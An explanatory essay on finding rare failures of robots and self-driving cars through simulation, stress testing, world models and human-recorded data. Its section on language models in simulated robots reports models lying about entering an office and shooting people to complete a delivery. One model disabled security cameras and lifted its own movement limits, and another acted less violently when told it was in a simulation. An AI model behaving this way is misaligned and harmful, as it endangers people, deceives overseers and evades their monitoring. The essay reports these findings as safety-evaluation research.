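Suppose the kitchen floor is wet on 1 in 10,000 of the robot's trips. The robot drops the glass on 20 percent of wet trips and never on dry ones, so the true rate is 2 drops per 100,000 trips. If developers simulate 1,000 ordinary trips, they have a 98 percent chance of seeing no drops. If they instead make the floor wet in half of the runs, they see about 100 drops in 1,000 runs, which is 5,000 times the true rate.

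Each wet run gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The 100 drops therefore count as 0.02 drops, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.00002, the correct rate. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Fail}(\theta_i)\,\frac{f(\theta_i)}{g(\theta_i)}$$

where θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the scene in run *i*, Fail is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *f* is the scene's probability in real use, and *g* is its probability in the search. In the example, the typical error of the estimate is just under 10 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to do as well.

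*f* has to come from observing real kitchens, because the simulator cannot supply it. If real floors are wet on 1 in 1,000 trips, the true drop rate is ten times the estimate, and no number of simulated runs would reveal the error.

Importance sampling saves an enormous amount of computing when developers have a good idea of where the failures are, but its estimates can be badly wrong when failures also occur in conditions it rarely samples. Suppose the robot also drops the glass on 1 in 100,000 dry trips, perhaps because of a reflection. The true rate is then 3 per 100,000, but the 500 dry runs will almost certainly contain no drop, and the estimate will stay near 2. If a dry drop does occur by chance, its weight is almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 per 100,000, which developers might reasonably take for a software error.

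### Letting the surroundings act as an opponent

The kitchen example fixes the scene before the robot starts to move, but many accidents depend on what happens afterward, such as a pedestrian hesitating, stepping forward and then turning back. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, too many to cover by sampling them evenly.

Adaptive stress testing treats the surroundings as an opponent that chooses a disturbance at every step. A disturbance might be a change in a pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor reading. The opponent learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward, and Kim describes its goal as the most likely sequence that ends in failure. If *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the disturbance at step *t*, and the disturbances are independent, the search looks for

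$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in failure}$$

Without the probabilities, the opponent would learn to make pedestrians leap out too close for any car to avoid them. Suppose such a leap has a probability of one in a million, while ten small hesitations, each with a probability of one half, cause the same crash. The hesitations together have a probability of about one in 1,000, so the search would select them over the leap. They are also more useful to the developers, who may be able to correct a car that misreads hesitation.

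The search returns one example of a failure, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate. A thousand slightly less likely sequences might together carry more risk than that one.

Reinforcement learning has trouble when rewards are sparse, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) points out. An opponent rewarded only for a crash may practice for a very long time before it gets a reward. In most moments of ordinary traffic, nothing the neighboring cars might do would cause a crash, so the opponent learns almost nothing from these moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this by cutting such moments from the training data and joining the critical ones together.

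The trained background cars drive normally until a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in, is likely to be informative. Importance weights then correct for the extra danger. The researchers tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on a physical highway track and an urban track. They report that the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speed-up would reduce the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation to between 2,750 and 275,000.

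This speed-up did not remove the need for real driving, because the traffic simulation relied on recordings of how people normally drive. Those recordings supply the *f* in the weights, so if they underestimate how often drivers cut in, the corrected crash rate will also be too low. But the cars that collected the recordings didn't have to drive themselves.

### Putting language models in simulated robots

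Besides physical failures such as a dropped glass or a crash, a simulated robot can expose bad judgment, including in AI models that seem to have good judgment in conversation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the hypotheticals, but they did much worse with the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings.

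In one scenario, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. In another, the robot entered a private office. Claude Fable 5.1 denied this in 62 of 100 simulations, even though it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

These two failures seem different in kind. A written question about a toddler and a knife includes the most important fact, while a model that controls a robot has to work out who is in the room and what they are holding. Better perception might prevent many such mistakes, but it would not help with the office failure, because a model that has already inferred where it has probably been doesn't need a better camera to answer honestly.

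Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the counts do not reflect real-world rates. With 100 runs, the 95 percent range for the failure rate in the knife scenario is roughly 21 to 40 percent, but this applies only to that simulated scene. Nobody has measured how often a household robot would encounter a similar situation. Still, the study is good evidence that developers can find serious failures without a physical robot, including in situations that would be unethical to test with a real toddler.

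Physical versions of these tests need stand-ins for people, and hardware problems can interrupt them. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes 300 trials of five dangerous tasks with real robot arms. One task was to stab a baby doll, and 25 of the trials ended because the arm overheated.

Researchers can also test far more violent situations in simulation. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told five models to deliver a package with an armed simulated robot. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. When a man was beating a worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models never shot anyone. Behavior this frequent is easy to detect in 30 runs, so the hard part was thinking of the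 scenarios.

In a third scene, a person sprayed graffiti, and no model shot anyone. However, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* (2026) reports that in three runs GPT-5.6 entered a staff-only room, turned off the security cameras and removed limits on its own movement. A checking program that looked only for violence would have passed all three runs. Developers can therefore learn from reading the records of runs that pass, though they can't read millions of them.

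Other failures appear in simulation without a special scene. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only its own notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together put only five dishes in the rack, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. In a separate test with a fragile dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once despite a warning in the instructions.

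The best model completed 61 of its 100 attempts. At this level of reliability, developers have more failures than they can fix, so looking for rare ones would be premature.

### Scenes from a world model

Engineers have to build an elephant before it can appear in a conventional simulator, but a world model can generate one from a written request. Waymo (2026) has built a world model for its self-driving cars by adapting Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data, which are distances measured with lasers, as well as camera images.

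Engineers can control the Waymo World Model by describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or by changing what the car itself does. For example, they can test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded drive tend to produce broken images when the car strays too far from its original route. According to Waymo, the world model stays realistic because it can fill in what the cameras didn't record.

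The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, which it describes as situations "never directly observed by our fleet". Simulating them is an advance over replaying old drives, because the fleet had covered nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and could cover as many again without encountering events this rare.

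An engineer who asks for an elephant on a suburban street has already thought of the scene, and the model probably creates it by combining what it learned about elephants from some videos and about streets from others. The car's reaction could still be a discovery. If the software mistook the elephant's legs for four pedestrians, the simulation would have revealed a failure that nobody had to think of beforehand. Many dangerous situations may also be new combinations of recorded things, like Koopman's person with one hand on a stop sign.

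However, the model also generates the elephant's movements and lidar image, so the car might react badly to a flaw in the data that no real elephant would cause. Waymo's announcement shows that the range of scenes is wide. It does not include the number of failures that the world model has exposed or a measure of how closely its output matches real sensor data, so it is unclear how many real weaknesses the company has found.

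Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. It considers these simulations the most realistic because they start from something that happened. A stranger's dashcam may also have recorded a situation that no engineer would have thought to simulate, without a robot having to be there.

World models do little to help estimate how often edge cases occur. People are more likely to film a tornado than an uneventful trip to work, and more likely to share the video, so how often a model trained on such videos produces a tornado is a poor guide to how often a car will encounter one.

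### Reading the numbers

Kim's results show how much a simulated failure rate depends on the choice of scenes. A Franka arm under scripted control succeeded in 33 percent of runs spread evenly over the parameters, in 64 percent near the boundary, and in all of the 68 scenarios used to test the vision-language-action models. The arm's success rate in a factory depends on what it has to lift there, so none of these figures measures it.

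Language models may behave differently when they know that a situation isn't real. *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* reports that in the scene with the beaten worker, GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in 7 of 10 runs when its instructions mentioned only the delivery, and in 1 of 10 when they also said that it was in a simulation. The samples are small, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. A model that recognizes a simulation without being told might therefore look safer there than it would be in a real environment.

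Importance sampling cannot correct for a policy that behaves differently in tests.

It is also hard to know when a list of failures is complete. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't apply directly, because a search is designed to return to the kinds of scene where it has already found failures. Developers could instead run two independent searches and compare the results, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the first search finds 40 kinds of failure and the second finds 30, including 20 of the first search's 40. If the second search also found half of the kinds that the first one missed, its 30 are half of the total. There are then about 60 kinds, of which the two searches have missed about 10.

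If some failures are harder to find than others, both searches will tend to miss the same ones, and the true number will be higher than 60. Even a perfect count would include only failures that the simulator can represent. If it can't represent milk on the floor, for example, both searches will miss any failures the milk would cause, however closely their results agree.

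## Do simulated failures match physical ones?

Developers who find failures in a simulator still have to learn how many also occur on the physical robot. They can check by running the same cases on both. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in simulation, such as when the robot drops a mug because the simulated handle is more slippery than the real one. A miss is a failure that occurs only in reality, such as when the robot carries the mug safely in the simulator but drops it in the kitchen.

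False alarms waste time, and they can do harm if developers retrain a policy to cope with physics that exists only in the simulator. But a short physical test exposes them, because developers know which case to try. Misses don't appear on a list of simulated failures, so developers don't know which cases to try. Only misses bear directly on whether robots have to operate in real environments. If they are very rare, developers can find nearly all failures in simulation and confirm them in a laboratory, but if they are common, somebody has to look for failures with a physical robot.

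Many studies can't count them. Researchers who re-create only the simulated failures on hardware learn about false alarms alone. Comparing failure rates doesn't reveal misses either. Let *a* be the share of cases that fail in both settings, *f* the share of false alarms and *m* the share of misses. Then

$$p_{\text{sim}}-p_{\text{real}}=(a+f)-(a+m)=f-m$$

Suppose a robot fails in four of ten scenes in simulation and in four of the same ten in reality. The failure rates match even if it never fails in the same scene in both. In that case, the simulation has produced four false alarms and missed four real failures. To count misses, researchers have to physically run cases that passed in simulation, or check whether a simulator reproduces failures from the field.

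### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated cases on a test track. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and had the open-source driving software Apollo drive through it. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and walked on. They varied the delay before the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before the stop, and the length of the stop. They counted a run as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other. This is a narrow margin, because the car's front bumper is 2.1 meters from its center.

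About 2 percent of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to test on the track: two that were unsafe, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe by a wide margin. A real car running Apollo then drove 23 times toward a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
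| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

Of the runs marked unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision with the dummy. Of those marked safe, 93.3 percent stayed safe. Simulation missed one of the six physical failures. The sample is so small that, even if all the runs were independent, the share of simulated-safe runs that turn out unsafe could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 32 percent.

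The table makes the false alarms look worse than they were, because repeated runs of the same case varied widely. In one of the two unsafe cases, the car hit the dummy on the first run and stayed more than 6 meters away on the fourth. Both cases produced at least two unsafe runs out of four, so a developer who repeated the tests would have confirmed both. Results for the miss varied just as much. The car kept 5.85 meters from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 meters in one of three runs on the track.

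A single miss can matter a lot when nearly all the cases are safe in simulation. There, about 26 cases were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If the track results applied to all of them, driving every case once would give about 16 unsafe runs from the cases that failed in simulation and 85 from those that passed. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because the miss came from a case that the researchers had picked for being close to failure, and all five runs of the wide-margin cases were safe. But five runs are far too few to establish how safe the wide-margin cases are.

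A good fix for the failures the developers did find might also have prevented the one they missed. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and found that in four of the six unsafe runs, including the missed one, Apollo had switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. Developers would have discovered this problem by investigating the two simulated failures on the track. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

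Some of the mismatch arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The researchers therefore reran the simulations with the timings measured on the track and compared the paths. The real and simulated drives were still 5 to 11 units apart where they diverged most, on a scale that counts a meter and a second equally. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. Repeated simulations of the same case differed from one another by about 1 to 4 units.

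Track tests of this kind can rule out common failures that the simulation misses, but they are too slow to rule out rare ones. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 runs without a failure, or 12 days at 25 runs a day, to show that fewer than 1 percent of runs that are safe in simulation are unsafe in reality. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are unsafe, they would need 30,000 runs, which would take more than three years.

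### Bugs that developers already know

Researchers can also start with real failures and check whether a simulator could have revealed them. At the French laboratory LAAS, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017) examined 33 bugs from the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. According to LAAS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, most did not depend on fine physical detail, and a simple simulator would have been enough to find them. Only one needed a highly realistic simulator, because it involved mechanical vibration.

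In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues studied 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and ground vehicles that runs on more than a million machines. Only 10 of the bugs required physical hardware, and four of those affected only lights and sounds, although the researchers had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation. Another 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person throwing the plane into the air, and 13 occurred only when the software had to handle several events at once. At least 183 of the 228 bugs, or 80 percent, therefore required none of these conditions.

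Many of the bugs were logic errors, including two that hardly depend on physics. In one, a drone that received a command to arm its motors when they were already armed could not arm them again after the next disarming. In the other, one missing statement in the code made a command to release the parachute also start a motor.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates how many of the bugs simulation would have found. Timperley and colleagues mostly judged the bugs by reading the code changes, and ran the faulty software only in some cases. It was often unclear whether the developers had first noticed a bug in the field or in simulation, and a bug found in a simulator can already occur in one. Simple bugs may also be overrepresented because they are easier to report and fix. Any failure that the developers never diagnosed has no fix, so it would not appear in the collection.

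Reproducing a known bug is also much easier than finding an unknown one. The sequence arm, arm, disarm, arm exposes the bug in the drone that would not rearm. If the drone accepts ten different commands, a random sequence of four has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching it. More than a third of the ArduPilot bugs appeared only in certain configurations. If this one had required a setting that is switched on in 1 of 20 tests, the chance would be 1 in 200,000. An engineer who knows about the bug can reproduce it in one run and knows to check whether the motors arm.

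### A weeding robot tested both ways

LAAS researchers gave simulation a harder test with Oz, a small robot from the French company Naïo that weeds between rows of vegetables. They ran a new version of its software through randomly generated virtual fields while Naïo tested the same software outdoors, and they did not learn the outdoor results until they compared the two. The robot failed in 192 of 400 simulated runs.

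Simulation reproduced three of the five problems found in the outdoor tests. One of the three, a badly controlled U-turn at the end of a row, caused most of the outdoor failures. The robot also steered into the crop when it lost sight of the plants, and it was slow to line up at the start of a row. The other two problems appeared only outdoors. Flaws in the camera image made a single marker stake look like two, which never happened with the simulator's clean images. The robot also skidded and misjudged its position, which the simulator could not reproduce because the engineers had left out ground friction to save computing time.

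Simulation therefore missed two of the five kinds of problem, but a much smaller share of the individual failures, because most of those came from the U-turn. LAAS describes the agreement with the field as good. The simulated runs also showed that the robot's U-turns could take up more room than the rules allowed. Nobody had noticed this outdoors, where the operator judged the robot by eye, but Naïo confirmed it. Two other simulated problems were false alarms. The robot went too fast downhill because the physics was simplified, and it stopped too late after an error because of a bug in the simulator's code.

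Hindsight helped the researchers find failures in simulation, such as the robot's slow start to a row. This had occurred in the simulated runs all along, but the automatic checks missed it. The researchers found it only after they heard about the outdoor failures and wrote a new check. Without that information, they would have found two of the five problems. Sometimes, however, the simulation revealed the right fault through a different cause. Outdoors, the robot lost its row where many plants in succession had failed to grow. The virtual rows had no gaps that long, but their bumpy ground disturbed the robot's laser sensor and exposed the same weakness.

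### Predicting failures of learned policies

Engineers wrote most of the software in these studies by hand, and they could trace many failures to a rule or a line of code. A learned policy may fail in ways that are hard to predict, because an image looks slightly unfamiliar. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations to grasp objects. It succeeded about 65 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and about as often with a person standing close to the table, but its success rate fell to about 10 percent when the researchers changed the table's height by a few centimeters.

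Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues tried to predict such drops without running the robot in the altered scenes. Their method does not simulate the robot's movements. An image generator edits the robot's first camera view, for example by adding a trash can or turning the light blue. The method then measures how far the policy's internal representation of the edited picture lies from those of familiar pictures, and flags the picture if the distance is above a threshold. For a change *f*, the prediction is simply

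$$R_f\approx 1-\alpha_f$$

where *R*<sub>*f*</sub> is the success rate and α<sub>*f*</sub> is the share of edited pictures that the method flags. The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the right answer in ordinary conditions. For a policy that succeeds 65 percent of the time, the method flags about 35 percent of ordinary pictures. If it flags 90 percent of the pictures with a different table height, the predicted success rate is 10 percent.

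Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials, with two policies and twelve changes to lighting, background, table height and nearby objects or people. The predicted success rate was off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates across the changes was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 means the order matched perfectly. They consider even the larger error roughly within the noise of success rates measured in about 20 trials. That noise would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, so their explanation is convincing for the first policy but less so for the second.

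The predictions were good enough to guide retraining. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes under which the first policy was predicted to do worst, then retrained it. Its success rate under those changes rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under other lights and backgrounds for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

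This precision is far too coarse for edge cases. An average error of 10 percentage points is 1,000 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The method also depends entirely on what a camera can see, so it predicts no change if an object becomes heavier without looking different. Its edited pictures changed the color of the light but not the shadows, and an object added to the overhead view did not match the one added to the view from the robot's wrist.

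World models go further because they generate a whole run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record as it moved. A policy chose movements, the model generated the resulting video, and the policy responded to that video. People then judged whether each eight-second run had succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 physical trials covering five tasks and eight versions of the policy.

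In familiar scenes, the simulated success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones and ranked the versions of the policy accurately. The team then edited the scenes to change the background, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or add a new object to pick up. For the best version, the simulation correctly ranked new objects as the hardest change, followed by the background. Across the kinds of change, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The videos also showed why the robot failed with new objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a familiar banana.

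The robot succeeded less often in the generated videos than in reality, so by the formula at the start of this section, the simulation must have produced more false alarms than misses. The success rates alone are not enough to calculate the number of misses. A simulator with 15 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses would have the same 10-point gap as one with 10 percent false alarms and no misses.

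The team also used the model to look for dangerous behavior. In one generated scene, the robot followed an instruction to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. Both failures also occurred when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that a generated video can reveal a real danger before anyone is at risk. But the researchers checked only for false alarms, and only in a few chosen examples. To count the dangers the model missed, they would also have had to physically run scenes in which the simulated robot behaved well.

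The match was weakest when the robot touched objects, especially small ones. In one generated run, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Choromanski and colleagues also note that the model cannot yet generate runs of a minute or more, so it could not show a mistake in the first few seconds causing a failure much later.

### Why walking transfers better than handling

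Training in simulation has worked especially well for walking. Developers commonly train legged robots to walk in a simulator, then run the same policy on the physical machine with little or no further training. Policies for handling objects have been much harder to transfer, even though both tasks depend on contact and friction.

A gripper shows how a small error in friction can decide the outcome. Two fingers that each press with a force *N* can hold an object of mass *m* if

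$$2\mu N\ge mg$$

where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A half-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 6 newtons, the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.41. Suppose that the coefficient is 0.45 in the simulator, but only 0.35 on the real bottle because it is wet. The simulated robot holds the bottle and the real one drops it, which is a miss. If the two values were the other way around, the result would be a false alarm.

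Suppose a walking robot needs a friction coefficient of 0.3 to avoid slipping and the floor provides 0.7. An error of 0.1 in the simulated coefficient would not change whether the robot slips. The robot can also recover from a small slip with its next step, while a gripper cannot recover from dropping a glass.

Walking also requires developers to model less. They know the robot's weight, joints and motors because they or their suppliers built them, and only the feet normally touch the ground. The robot can balance largely by sensing its joint angles and tilt, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic pictures. To handle the remaining uncertainty, developers vary friction, weight and random pushes during training so that the range includes the conditions the real robot will face. This works because one cautious way of walking suits most of that range. But no single grip suits both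 a full bottle and a paper cup, so the robot has to tell them apart, and the simulator has to model how each looks, bends and slips.

The advantage shrinks when the ground becomes complicated. On wet tiles with a friction coefficient of 0.3, an error of 0.1 determines whether the robot slips, and mud or a loose rug changes shape underfoot like a sponge in a gripper. Oz has wheels and handles nothing delicate, yet its skidding was one of the two problems that simulation missed. A reliable gait also doesn't ensure that a robot walks to the right place. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation* (2025) describes automatically generated obstacle courses in simulation that revealed critical weaknesses in the navigation of ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot.

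Developers can simulate how robots handle objects with either a physics simulator or a world model. A physics simulator models contact on sound principles, but is hard to tune for soft materials and liquids. A world model avoids that tuning, but may get the contact wrong. Because their weaknesses differ, some failures that one misses should appear in the other.

Both can miss a failure that depends on something invisible, such as whether a milk carton is full. Developers need a physical robot to expose this failure, but they can do so in a laboratory instead of a customer's kitchen if they think to test both a full carton and an empty one.

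## Can people collect the missing cases instead of robots?

Developers may never think to test a robot with a half-empty milk carton, but someone who films a month of breakfasts will pour from several. The filming requires a real kitchen but not a robot. The claim that robots need to operate in real environments therefore has two parts, that developers need data from real places and that robots have to collect it. Experiments can test these separately by changing where the data comes from or whether people or robots collect it.

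### Homes against laboratories

In *Robot Learning in Homes*, Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018) tested whether it matters where robots collect their training data. They suspected that robots trained in laboratories came to rely on the laboratories' plain backgrounds and familiar tabletops. They built robots for less than $3,000 each by mounting a small arm on a wheeled base, and put them in six homes. The robots moved at random within a 2-meter-wide area and made about 28,000 attempts to pick up objects that the researchers had scattered there.

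The team then tested a robot in three other homes with 20 new objects. In 240 attempts, a model trained on the home data succeeded 62 percent of the time, and one trained on laboratory data succeeded 18 percent of the time. But the laboratory data came from Baxter, a more expensive and more accurate robot, so the gap may not be due only to where the data was collected.

A second comparison avoids this problem because the same cheap robots collected both datasets, and the researchers trained the same kind of model on each to predict from a picture whether a particular grasp would succeed.

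| Training data | Correct predictions, laboratory grasps | Correct predictions, home grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 71.2 percent | 56.1 percent |
| Homes | 71.1 percent | 73.0 percent |

Home data improved the accuracy of predictions for homes by 17 percentage points and barely reduced it for the laboratory. This is good evidence for collecting data in real places, but it doesn't show who should collect it, because robots made every grasp in both sets. Gupta and colleagues also described a circular problem in which robots needed data from homes to get better but were not good enough to collect it. People can solve this problem because they already know how to pick things up.

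### Thirty-two places and one afternoon

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people collected all the training data by using hand-held grippers to demonstrate two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In each of 32 places, they used a different bottle or mouse and recorded 120 demonstrations. The researchers trained policies on various portions of this data and ran them on a robot arm in eight new places, with two new objects in each. Testers awarded points for each step of the task, and the researchers converted the points to a score between 0 and 1.

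The gap between a policy's score and a perfect one shrank roughly as a power law:

$$1-S\approx\beta M^{-a}$$

Here *S* is the score, *M* is the number of places (each with its own object), and β and *a* are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Adding demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 32 places, scores stopped improving after about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. In another experiment, people recorded more than 6,400 demonstrations with 64 objects in 16 places, and a policy trained on all of them did no better than one trained on 800.

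The researchers then tried this method on two new tasks, folding a towel once and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded 87.5 and 90 percent of the time in places that weren't in its training data. *RDT2* describes a model trained on much more data, over 10,000 hours of demonstrations recorded with a hand-held device. The model can control different kinds of robot.

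A success rate of 90 percent is far from the range where edge cases matter. In the mouse task, the policy trained on 32 places scored 0.933, and the researchers predict that 0.99 would take 1,191 places. These numbers imply that *a* is about 0.53, so each doubling of the number of places closes about 30 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Reaching 0.999 would take about 95,000 places. At that afternoon's pace, 24 people could record the demonstrations in a year, not counting the time needed to find the places.

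Whether the trend continues that far is unknown. The researchers' formula doesn't include a floor, meaning a gap that would remain however many places were added, because they considered their six data points too few to estimate one. There will be a floor if human demonstrations always lack something that a robot needs.

The study also depended on robots for testing. The researchers ran more than 15,000 physical rollouts because a policy's error on held-out recordings often did not match its performance on the arm. The failures appeared only when a robot tried the task, and people then supplied the data that fixed them.

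### Learning from video of people

People can't go about their day normally with a gripper in each hand. Cameras interfere less, so people can record far more with them. Леви reports, citing company figures, that more than 86,000 people contribute to Figure's Index dataset each week and add about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. If 10,000 customers each ran a household robot for two hours a day, the robots would record only 20,000 hours a day.

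If an event occurs once in 10,000 hours of housework, a dataset growing at this rate should gain about five examples a day. This assumes that people film a fair sample of their lives, which is doubtful because someone paid to record a chore may well switch off the camera when a child falls over or a pan catches fire.

A robot also has to be able to learn from the video despite having a different body from the person in it. Finding a way through a room seems to transfer well. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes training a robot to walk through cluttered homes on request, for example to the kitchen table, using only video that people had recorded as they went about their homes.

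Handling objects is harder because a robot's fingers differ from a person's. Physical Intelligence, the American company that developed π0.5, reported in December 2025 that adding human video to a model's training roughly doubled its performance in situations shown only in the video. The benefit appeared only when the model had already learned from a wide variety of robot data.

The largest physical test of learning from human video is the one in 30 homes, where training on Index raised the success rate of Figure's Helix 2.5 model from about 9 to 56 percent. Figure had taught the robots the three tasks in other places, with the same task data in both cases. According to Infobae, the evaluations were blind, and no single task in the test made up more than 1.9 percent of Index. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the results by task:

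| Task | Completed without Index | Completed with Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with an older policy that was trained and tested on one of the tasks in the same place. Helix 2.5 matched the older policy's success rate with half as much task-specific data, even though it was working in unfamiliar homes. People's recordings had apparently replaced much of the data that Figure would otherwise have had to collect on site.

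But Figure's results have had no independent peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes, and the homes may have been easier than most. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented them. The robots worked with the existing furniture, but Figure had chosen the toys, towels and bedding in advance. The reporter for 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch, thought the homes still looked a lot like 30 well-lit showrooms.

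Competitors focused on the 183 failures. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, took them as proof that policies trained by imitation can't generalize. That conclusion is too strong, because the robots often succeeded in homes and with objects absent from their data. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, which also makes a household robot, made the more relevant objection that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization.

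The grading was strict, so the robots were more capable than 56 percent suggests. To pass the tidying task, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. If its chances with each toy were independent, a 40 percent completion rate implies that it succeeded with about 94 percent of the toys. The same calculation gives 89 percent for each of the four towels. Even so, dropping or misplacing one toy in 16 is a common failure.

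Common failures make rare ones harder to find. A hazard that arises in 1 of 1,000 attempts had only a 34 percent chance of appearing at least once in Figure's 420 attempts. If it did appear, it was one of 183 failures, most of which presumably had more ordinary causes. Any attempt that needed a safety intervention ended at that point, so the robot never encountered problems that might have arisen later. Some hazards were also very unlikely to arise in a rented home, such as a family's toddler taking the toys back out of the basket.

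Figure expects more video to reduce the failures. It trained four models on increasingly large parts of Index, with the largest part eight times the size of the smallest, and found that the error in predicting recorded actions fell steadily with each doubling. It also forecast the largest model's error almost exactly from the results of the smaller ones. However, in the experiments with hand-held grippers, that kind of error was often a poor guide to success on a robot, so we can't tell from this trend how much video it would take to raise the success rate from 56 percent to 99.

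### Searching recordings for rare cases

Nobody can watch 50,000 hours of new video a day, so developers need other ways to find the few minutes that show missing cases. Makers of self-driving cars have the most experience with this. In 2025 Waymo released a dataset for end-to-end driving, in which one policy turns camera images directly into a path for the car. The dataset contains 4,021 short segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that occur in less than 0.03 percent of everyday driving.

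Developers typically build such a collection by using software to filter driving logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking or an unusual object in the road. People then review the flagged cases and discard the false alarms. If Waymo's percentage refers to driving time, 12 hours of these situations correspond to at least 40,000 hours on the road. Waymo could draw on that much driving because it already had a fleet.

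But the cars didn't have to drive themselves to record these scenes. A thousand commuters with dashcams, each driving an hour a day, would record 40,000 hours in 40 days. Finding rare situations takes a lot of exposure, but people can provide much of it.

Knowing what to search for is harder. A filter for hard braking won't find situations that the human driver handled calmly and correctly but where a policy would have done something dangerous. Developers can look for such cases by running the policy on the recording and flagging moments when it would have acted differently from the driver. Many of these differences will be harmless, such as changing lanes a little later.

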